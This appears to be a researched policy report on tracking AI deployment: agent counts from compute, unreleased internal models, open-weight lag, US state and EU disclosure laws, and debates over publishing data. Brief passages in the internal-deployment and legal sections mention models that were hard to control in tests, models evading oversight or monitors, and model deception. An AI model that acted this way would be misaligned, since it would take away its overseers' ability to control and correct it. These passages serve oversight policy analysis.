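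An earlier estimate from Epoch AI tried to measure work instead of hours. It put the number of "digital workers" that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy in 2025 at about 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The calculation starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day and divides them by the number that one human worker would need. Epoch AI tried two ways of finding that number:

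| Method | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take a person 8 hours | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Another method divides OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's, which gives only about 100,000 workers. All three estimates are for the same hardware, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from how they define one worker.

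Speed creates a similar problem. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that one company will run about a million copies of an AI system at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its compute. Fifty million copies at human speed would produce the same amount of thought, so the company could report either number for the same capabilities.

### From chips to agents

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail to work out an estimate step by step. It covers 1.9 million Nvidia GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed they were all running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model whose design is public.

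The number of tokens the chips can produce depends heavily on how much text the model has to process. The model first processes the whole input and stores the results in memory, then rereads them as it writes its output, so long inputs require more computing time and memory traffic. Epoch AI calculated the theoretical speed and then adjusted it to fit 111 real test runs, which lowered the estimated speed for short requests by about a third. For requests with 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one of its two settings for agents, the result is 6 billion output tokens a second.

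The last step is to divide this by what each agent uses:

simultaneous agents = (tokens per second × share of capacity used for agents) ÷ (tokens per second per agent × share of time the agent is writing)

Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. If every chip runs agents and the agents never pause, the count is 6 billion ÷ 35, or about 171 million agents. This matches the top of Li and Bye's range only by coincidence, since they assume different chips and models. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, then several together.

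| Assumption | Simultaneous agents |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 171 million |
| Input of 128,000 tokens, which cuts output to 500 million tokens a second | 14 million |
| 100 tokens a second per agent | 60 million |
| One fifth of capacity used for agents | 34 million |
| Agents write a quarter of the time and otherwise wait for their tools | 686 million |
| Long input, faster agents and one fifth of capacity together | 1 million |

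Every row assumes the same chips and model, yet the highest figure is almost 700 times the lowest. The 686 million figure is probably too high, because waiting agents still take up memory. The figures also depend on the model, and Epoch AI notes that outsiders know little about the design of the leading closed models. If the model needed five times as much computing per token, every figure in the table would fall to roughly a fifth of its value.

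Actual use gives a much lower figure than capacity. Epoch AI quotes an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Most of these are input tokens. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, the output is about 190 million tokens a second, enough for 5.5 million agents at 35 tokens a second. Since many of the tokens come from search summaries and ordinary chats, the number of agents writing at any moment was probably lower. But the token total has been growing about tenfold a year, so the figure was out of date by late 2026.

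Chip totals are a poor guide to growth in the number of agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while ordinary computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Assuming a fixed number of agents per H100-equivalent would therefore underestimate the capacity for agents by more than 40% after a year.

### Who could count

The companies that run the models have the best data. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so three companies' logs would cover much of their use. These companies also have the main records of their own internal use of agents, which can change quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth among OpenAI's researchers by what their use would cost at customer prices.

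OpenAI reports that the number of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, who are not developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025. The figure comes without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from 1,000 to 137,000 or from 10,000 to 1.37 million. It also counts users rather than agents, so someone running 50 agents counts once.

Providers' logs also have gaps. When another company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may see 51 streams of requests from that company's account without being able to tell whether they come from one agent with 50 helpers or from 51 people using a chatbot. No provider has logs for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

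Agent platforms are better able to count configured agents and running instances, because they have to start and stop them. HubSpot, for example, could count the agents customers build with its Breeze platform and measure how long each one runs. But Breeze uses OpenAI's models, so the same agents would also appear in OpenAI's logs, and adding the two companies' totals would count them twice. Website operators can count visiting agents that identify themselves, but can't tell whether the same agents have also visited other sites.

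Government statisticians could combine such counts, but they have no standard way to do so yet. The MIT Media Lab has called for an "agentic census", pointing out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring AI agents. Its researchers have built models that simulate millions of people and agents, which could help predict how agents will affect a city or an industry. These models can't replace a census because the number of agents is one of their inputs.

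Identifiers would make counting easier. ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the AI Agent Index that signs its web requests cryptographically. Websites can check each signature against a public key that OpenAI has published. Another program can copy ChatGPT Agent's user-agent string but can't produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key. The check confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which of its running instances sent it. If the programmer's 51 agents all signed their requests this way, a website's operator could recognise the 102 requests as agent traffic but couldn't tell whether one agent or 51 had made them.

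Counting instances would require giving each one its own identifier, which creates a privacy problem. If an agent kept the same identifier for months, websites could compare their records and reconstruct what its owner had read, bought and asked about. A new identifier for every session would prevent most of this tracking, but it would make one person's agent look like hundreds. As a compromise, the provider could keep private which sessions belong to which user and publish only totals, though outsiders would then have to trust its count.

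Evasion is harder to solve. A website that recognises an agent can block it or charge for access, so the agent's developer may prefer it to look like a person. Browser Use, one of the 30 products, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Anyone who runs an open-source agent can also remove its identifier. A count of agents that identify themselves is therefore a lower limit on the number visiting a site.

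New labels can also create false trends. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a default policy that treats search, agent use and training separately, and began applying it to new customers on 15 September. Prince hopes the policy will encourage companies with mixed-use crawlers to split them by purpose, which would make Cloudflare's data much more useful for studying agents. But when a company moves its agents from a mixed-use crawler to a separate one, recorded agent traffic will jump even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. If websites then start blocking the newly labelled agents, some developers may disguise them, and recorded agent traffic could fall while the number of agents keeps growing.

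## Models used inside AI companies before or without release

AI companies use many of their models internally before the public can use them. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released. Such use produces no downloads, customer payments or visits to a public website, so trackers lack their usual evidence.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment in much the same way, as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers use the same model. This broader definition suits the study of risk, because a public model with access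 to a company's training systems could do as much harm there as a secret one. The narrower definition is better for studying what trackers miss.

Model databases depend on public documentation, but Epoch AI lists some unreleased systems, including Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which it dates to 8 May 2026. A capability index also requires someone with access to test the model and publish the results. AI co-mathematician has no score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

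### Evidence of unreleased models

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic spent 24 hours stress-testing the model's alignment before releasing it widely to staff, and later reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity. A tracker that counted the model's use from its announcement would have started at least six weeks late.

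Unreleased models have also produced published mathematics. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results. Outsiders can check the proofs without access to the model. But companies choose which results to publish, and a few successes don't show how the model performs on ordinary tasks or how long the company has had it.

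The most direct claim about the size of the gap between internal and public models comes from Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Axios reported on 24 November that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report is strong evidence that the gap exists but much weaker evidence of its size, because "far more powerful" can't be converted into months or index points.

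A few outsiders have had access to internal models. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues call this the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. Similar assessments could produce data for a tracker if the companies agreed to publish scores and dates.

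### How far public data understate the frontier

The argument that public data understate the frontier of AI has three premises: companies have stronger models than they have released, they use those models for important work, and the gap between those models and the released ones, in time or capability, is large or changing.

The best supported of these premises is that companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. A company has to finish and test a model before releasing it, so every public model was once unreleased. The cases above show that companies also use models during that period. However, the premise may not always hold, because a company that has just released a model may not yet have a better one working.

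There is also good evidence that AI does important work inside these companies, though most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. But in such statements, companies often don't say whether the model was public at the time. The evidence for Mythos is clearer because Anthropic described its wide use during development, before any release.

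The size of the gap is the weakest part of the argument, because a six-week lead would make little difference on the ECI at an ordinary rate of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.2. At that rate of almost one point a month, six weeks would add about 1.3 points, much less than the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 (155.4 to 165.8).

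An average over many benchmarks can also hide a large jump in one field. Anthropic reported a significant leap in Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which could matter a great deal even if the model's overall lead was small. Nobody can show that the gap between internal and released models is changing without measuring it at least twice in the same way, and no company publishes such a series.

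Companies can also have a lead over the public without having a different model. Kwon and Casper explain that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit private code or launch training runs. Customers with the public version can't do these things, but comparing models by name would show no gap.

Public data therefore almost certainly understate how capable the best existing AI is most of the time, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. This has little effect on user counts, because even thousands of employees are few beside a billion users, but it could have a much larger effect on estimates of how fast AI research is moving.

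### The lag between open-weight and closed models

An unmeasured gap can distort comparisons of open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a capability gap of 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). It had found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

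The method takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of simulations that resample the benchmark scores. Under a stricter test that requires a higher central score, the average lag rises to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scores 151.6, just below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. It has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter test, but it may well have under the looser one, because the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap so much.

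Both tests compare public models only. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. It also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But developers of open-weight models may have unreleased models too, so the lag between the best models that exist depends on both groups:

lag between existing models = measured lag + closed developers' release delay − open-weight developers' release delay

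If closed developers wait three months before releasing a finished model and open-weight developers wait two, then open-weight models that trail by four months at release trail by five months at completion. These delays are made up for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

The measured lag could shrink without open-weight developers catching up. Suppose closed developers start holding their models back for three months longer while everyone's research continues at the same pace. By the same formula, the measured lag would fall from four months to one, even though only the closed developers' release dates had changed. This could happen if Anthropic and OpenAI kept future models for internal use.

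The published figure is still useful for its original purpose. A business choosing between a downloadable model and a paid one needs to know how the available models compare, and an unreleased model doesn't affect that choice.

### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories. The table gives their main suggestions, with examples of what companies had already made public.

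| Category | Proposed disclosures | Examples of existing disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where their abilities differ, scores on benchmarks of AI research, and their share of the company's internal computing | Anthropic published Mythos's benchmark results before release |
| Usage | Kinds of task, how long models work without human direction, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | OpenAI described using Codex to debug a training run |
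| Safety measures | Monitoring, stress tests of safeguards, and results of tests for misalignment | OpenAI described how it monitors internal coding agents |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to incidents | Anthropic described its 24-hour test of Mythos |

The existing disclosures are useful, but each company picks its own subject and date, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's internal models with OpenAI's or follow either company over time. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A report tied to a model's release would miss research that never leads to a product.

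They would start with the four disclosures they think would be most useful for the least effort. Companies would report which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safety measures they use, and how much of the training process human experts review. The public would get a summary, and regulators or independent evaluators would get the sensitive details.

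This list is designed for overseeing risk and would be less useful for measuring the hidden frontier. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave both a lower priority. A tracker would need that kind of information. Epoch AI could use the date of a model's first wide internal use and one comparable test score to calculate how far ahead of public models it was. A company could provide both after releasing the model, when competitors would learn less from them.

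Verifying a company's report is harder than choosing the questions it should answer. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders could struggle to do this without access to the models. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That risk may deter outright lies, but it would do less to deter omissions.

A dispute over OpenAI's public commitments suggests that omissions are a problem. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on the loss of control over its models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company had not done so. Outsiders could spot this alleged omission because OpenAI had released the models and made its promise publicly. They would be much less likely to notice an omission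 in a confidential report on a model they had never heard of.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of three US state laws to deal with internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. As of early December 2026, it is the only one of the three in force.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 bring the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier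 AI* describes as based largely on the other two.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies can sign a code of practice that details how to meet them.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025 |
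| Who reports | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What they report on internal use | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | The same | The same | A general safety framework, and reports on marketed models that also cover their internal use |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | EU AI Office |
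| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | When a model reaches the market, with updates after material changes |
| Does the public see it? | No | No | No | The code doesn't specify what to publish about internal use |

The state laws define a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Outsiders often can't tell which models pass the compute threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the estimate "Speculative", so the true figure could be well above the threshold. Outsiders have no data for estimating the training compute of a model that a company has never mentioned.

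The revenue threshold could exempt a developer that kept its model entirely to itself, since it might have investors but no customers, and therefore little revenue. Such a developer would not have to send the quarterly summaries, however capable its model was, but in Illinois it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

The summaries may contain little that a tracker could use. Companies submit them through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where the clause calls for a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It doesn't require companies to list the models, their test scores or the dates when staff began using them. A company can also choose a different reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas in Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

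Each state requires companies to publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks before using a model "extensively" internally. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028. Under California's law, the framework must also address the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A framework describes procedures, so it could stay the same even if a company replaced all its internal models.

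California's legislators chose to keep risk assessments of internally used models secret. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made their summaries confidential. Yet the bill's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that information about frontier capabilities would benefit public trust. The Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts such summaries from freedom-of-information requests.

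Incident reports could reveal a little more because companies must state whether internal use was involved, but the definition of an incident is narrow. In Illinois, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, while deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. California's amendments also limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

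Illinois adds the strongest outside check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. They must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. An auditor could find out whether a company had assessed its internal models. The public would learn whether the company had followed its procedures, but not necessarily how capable the models were.

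### Trust and verification

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger for public models than for internal ones. When a company publishes a risk assessment of a public model, researchers can test the model and dispute the assessment. With internal use, only a state office sees the summary, and the office cannot test the model.

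*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as dividing responsibility between companies, which design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies, which check the companies' claims. The checking is the weaker part for internal use. Kwon and Casper found that neither the California nor the New York law includes an independent way to verify the summaries, and California has no equivalent of the Illinois audits.

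Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This automation would happen mostly inside companies, so regulators would need better information on internal use to notice it early. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the summaries.

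Federal action may supersede the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although state and foreign rules are converging on published safety frameworks. Illinois will let developers comply through equivalent federal rules, if those rules include independent audits.

### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined the California, New York and EU rules and a proposed federal law, and identified gaps in scope, timing and information. Their paper predates the final New York amendments and the Illinois law, but most of its criticisms still apply.

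The rules don't clearly say when internal use begins to count. California and New York require a review before a company uses a model "extensively", but don't define the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how much computing it uses or how much the company relies on the results. A week's trial by 50 researchers might be testing, and daily use by the same people two months later probably isn't, but there may be no particular day on which testing ended.

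The EU AI Act may cover models that a company uses only internally, but no court has settled the question. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, which seems to exclude internal ones. However, a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models in serious use within the EU. If so, these models should also need a full report, although Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework.

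Timing is a problem because internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a disclosure. The company decides which changes are large enough. The quarterly summary limits the delay, but six weeks of internal use could still begin and end between two summaries.

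The EU code handles timing somewhat better, because new tools or more computing power can require an update even if no report is due. But the company still decides whether a change undermines its earlier safety case. Many small changes could each seem unimportant but together produce a very different model.

The lack of information about internal models may be the hardest gap to close. A regulator cannot ask about a model it does not know exists, and the company may be its only source. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The act's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model left the developer's custody.

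New York and Illinois partly solve this by making large developers register. Illinois will also publish a list of those developers, but the registers will list developers rather than models. Whistleblowers could fill some of the remaining gaps. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious safety risks, but an engineer on another team might be the first to notice that staff were relying on an unassessed model.

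### The case against wider duties

The simplest objection is commercial secrecy. Competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from a report on how a company divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public only rough or delayed figures. That would protect most secrets, though even a delayed figure could reveal a company's long-term strategy. They also warn that news of a large shift towards internal research could push competitors to speed up their own.

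Security is a stronger reason to keep some details private. A description of a company's monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. A regulator's archive could become a target for spies, since it would describe valuable models that nobody else knew about. Illinois therefore tells officials to limit access to staff who need the information. These risks are much smaller for a count of internal models, or the date a model was first used, than for a description of its safeguards.

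Some companies might also test less thoroughly if they had to publish every weakness they found. Confidential reports reduce this risk, which is one reason to accept them even though they leave trackers with nothing to count.

The burden on companies is harder to judge because nobody has measured it. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models, and think later reports could reuse existing test results. But they didn't estimate how much money or staff time the reports would take. Continuous monitoring would cost more, and regulators would need experts who could interpret the results. Not all companies oppose wider duties. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

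The most difficult objection is that the boundary between research and use is unclear, a problem that better confidentiality or more money wouldn't solve. A model that helps write its successor is doing useful work and is also part of an experiment. Rules that covered every experiment might require researchers to report thousands of short-lived versions, most of them harmless, but if research were exempt, a company could describe almost any internal use as research.

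Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to decide which internally used models to regulate. Regulators could look at what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This fits the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company's own description. They could instead set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model, which would be easier to check. But a small model with permission to change the training code might stay below the threshold, while a much larger one that only summarised employees' meetings would exceed it.

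## Who holds the missing data, and the arguments over publishing it

Companies already have records of much of what trackers have to estimate. A cloud company knows how many chips it runs in Malaysia because it has to power, cool and insure them. An agent platform knows how many sessions it started yesterday because it bills customers for them. Outsiders resort to counting cooling towers because the companies keep these records private, sometimes for good reasons.

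### Six kinds of data holder

The last column of the table is a rough guess at how soon each holder could publish if it wanted to.

| Holder | What it already records | Reasons to share or withhold | Could outsiders check it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Users, tokens, agent sessions, internal models | Sharing wins trust and influence over policy, but can reveal strategy | Hardly, without access to the logs | Days |
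| Cloud providers | Chips at each site, use by each customer | Sharing reassures host governments, but customers expect secrecy | Partly, from chip sales, power permits and satellite images | Days to weeks |
| Chip makers | Sales to each buyer, some inspections | Sharing helps show that they obey export rules, but their buyers compete with one another | Partly, from company accounts and buyers' records | Weeks |
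| Governments | Permits, customs records, purchases, companies' confidential reports | Sharing can justify a policy or embarrass the people who made it | Partly, from other countries' records | Months |
| Statistical offices | Answers from firms and households | Publishing totals is their job, but they must protect individual answers | The method, but not the answers | Weeks to more than a year |
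| Independent researchers | Estimates and public documents | Sharing brings influence and grants, but some earn their living by selling data | Yes, if they publish their data and methods | Days to months |

The data that can be published fastest are often the hardest to check. OpenAI could publish its count of agent sessions within days, but nobody outside the company could verify it. One solution is to ask two holders for the same quantity. If Nvidia reported delivering 100,000 chips to a cloud company and the company reported running 80,000, the other 20,000 should be in transit, in storage or with a new owner, and an auditor could ask for the paperwork.

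Companies are more willing to share some kinds of data than others. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that leading AI companies had agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems. The pledge is voluntary, and Nolan mentions no common format, so each company may be able to publish the figures it likes best. On environmental impact, ten of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed disclose none of the key information, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

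Governments can make companies answer surveys. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centres, but these were voluntary. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. The answers can't produce a reliable total, because a company with 20 sites could report only its most efficient one.

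The EIA announced plans in April for a mandatory national survey, after a request from two senators, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). The EIA promised the senators that it would first run a second round of pilots in at least three more states. It is also asking about electricity that data centres generate on site, which would not appear in a utility's sales records.

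### When a holder should publish

The argument for publishing a figure has four premises:

1. A decision turns on the quantity.
2. Somebody already records it.
3. The holder can release a total without serious harm.
4. People can trust the figure.

If nobody collects the data yet, somebody has to start, and the benefits must also justify the cost of collecting it. The argument is much stronger for some quantities than for others, and it differs in this way between cloud compute and the number of running agents.

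In 2023, no country had data on its national AI computing capacity, according to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. A government deciding whether to pay for a public supercomputer needs to know how much computing capacity its universities and companies can already rent within the country. *The geography of AI compute*, also from the OECD, notes that a data centre's location affects response times, local jobs and a government's power to regulate it.

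According to the OECD's *AI compute* page, its software checks seven cloud providers' public systems to see which chips they offer in each "availability zone", a location with one or more data centres. Each zone gets the rank of its best chip, so a zone with eight A100s, a chip from 2020, ranks the same as one with 100,000 of Nvidia's far more powerful B300s. A government can learn that top-tier chips are available, but not whether there are enough to train a large model. The cloud providers know, because they have to avoid selling more capacity than they have.

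Publishing a national total can reveal a company's capacity if few companies operate in the country. If two companies have 60,000 and 40,000 H100 equivalents there and a statistical office publishes the total of 100,000, the smaller company can subtract its own 40,000 and learn its rival's exact capacity. With three companies, each can work out only the combined capacity of the other two. Statistical offices therefore often require at least three contributors. In the OECD's 2023 pilot, six providers had 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, an average of fewer than five regions per economy, so many small countries would probably have too few contributors. Their governments might have to ask the providers for the figures in confidence.

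Outsiders could check the published totals against chip sales, permits and satellite images, which would probably expose a figure three times too high but not one 20% too high. All four premises hold reasonably well for countries with several large providers.

The case for publishing the number of running agents is much weaker. It is hard to name a decision that would change if a country had 20 million agents instead of 10 million. Grid planners need to know how much power the agents use, labour ministries what work they finish, and financial regulators what payments they make. Even the platforms have only partial records. Publishing a world total would probably do little harm, but outsiders couldn't check it, and a company could inflate its figure by counting short-lived helper agents.

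It would be better to count payments by agents, because each payment has an amount, a date and two parties who can confirm it. A regulator may also need the total. But payment companies would first have to record which payments an agent started.

### Objections to publication

Companies have fought hardest over trade secrets in the EU. Since a 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power have had to report to a European database, according to White & Case's *Data centres and energy consumption*. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) revealed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had secured a clause that keeps data on individual sites secret. The final text differs from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words, according to the Irish Examiner's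 *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. The clause covers "all information and key performance indicators" for individual data centres, which the public can't obtain through freedom of information requests.

AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports that DigitalEurope had warned that competitors and campaign groups might request the data. The concern about competitors is reasonable. A rival that knew a site's capacity and monthly electricity use could estimate how much of the capacity was idle, and therefore how low a price the owner might accept from a new customer. Campaign groups are a weaker reason for secrecy, because embarrassing a company is different from taking its business secrets. The clause also makes no exception for old data, although a site's water use from three years ago would hardly help a competitor.

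Delays and rounding can protect recent data, but both make the figures less useful. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so a figure published at the end of that year with a one-year delay would have shown less than a third of the true capacity. Rounding can create false trends. If an agency rounded to the nearest 100,000 H100e, a country that grew from 140,000 to 160,000 would appear to double, from 100,000 to 200,000. Publishing a range would avoid the false jump.

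Detailed tables of AI use pose a serious privacy problem for users, even without names. If a table showed that 20 people at a small hospital had asked a chatbot about addiction, and the number rose to 21 in the week a new doctor arrived, colleagues might guess who had asked. A company also has to analyse private conversations to produce such a table. National totals carry much less risk, and companies can protect users by leaving out small groups or adding small random errors to the counts. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concludes that companies that host their own models can study how and why people use those models without compromising privacy.

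Thieves, saboteurs and hostile armies could use a list showing which buildings hold the most valuable chips and where their power supply is weakest. A national total reveals neither. Hiding the location of a large campus achieves little, because commercial satellite images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, according to FAS. The details worth protecting are mostly about what is inside the buildings, and few policy decisions require the public to know them.

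National totals may do more harm by feeding rivalry between states. If official figures showed that China's compute had doubled in a year, American officials might relax safety rules to stay ahead. If the figures showed China falling behind, those officials might conclude that export controls were working and tighten them. A government that expects either reaction has a reason to hide or falsify its figures.

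Keeping the figures secret doesn't remove the rivalry, since governments will act on estimates instead. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100 equivalents, so politicians can pick whichever end suits their argument. But delaying or rounding the published figures does little to answer the objection that publication fuels rivalry, because a rival can still see the long-term trend and react to it. The objection is strongest for figures on compute by country, which there are otherwise good reasons to publish.

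Another risk is that an official measure will focus attention on whatever is easiest to count. The OECD calculates the share of each country's availability zones that have top-tier chips. A government could raise its share to 100% with almost no new capacity by persuading cloud companies to put one top-tier chip in every zone. The tiers are also still unsettled, since the OECD lists one Google chip, the TPU v3, in both the first and the second. Statisticians can reduce the risk by publishing several measures side by side and labelling new ones as experimental. For AI agents, it may be better to wait for some agreement on what to count.

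A trusted intermediary could answer several of these objections by collecting each company's records, publishing only totals and letting auditors examine the originals in confidence. The records might not have to leave the company if AI companies ran a shared program on their own logs, much as national experts ran one for the OECD's study of firms in 15 countries. An auditor would still have to check that each company had used complete logs.

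### Informing a regulator and informing the public

Companies increasingly give information to governments without publishing it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, found that voluntary commitments and recent laws were focusing more on disclosure "behind closed doors". Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 AI developers for the study, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

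The report found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. The leading companies made significant progress in sharing usage data. The report's web page rates the other companies' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so it is unclear how far behind they are.

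Confidential data are enough for some decisions. *Information is Power* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a national laboratory's projection that data centres' share of US electricity demand could rise from 4.4% to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The advocacy group argues that grid operators can't plan reliably without data on individual sites. A national total would be of little help, because whether a power line overloads depends on local demand. The operators could use site data without publishing them.

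People who don't see the regulator's data also have decisions to make. Residents may want to oppose a data centre because of its water use, and a small company may want to know whether it can rent enough chips locally. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes and judge whether the regulator is doing its job. Without it, they won't know if an agency ignores an alarming report from a company.

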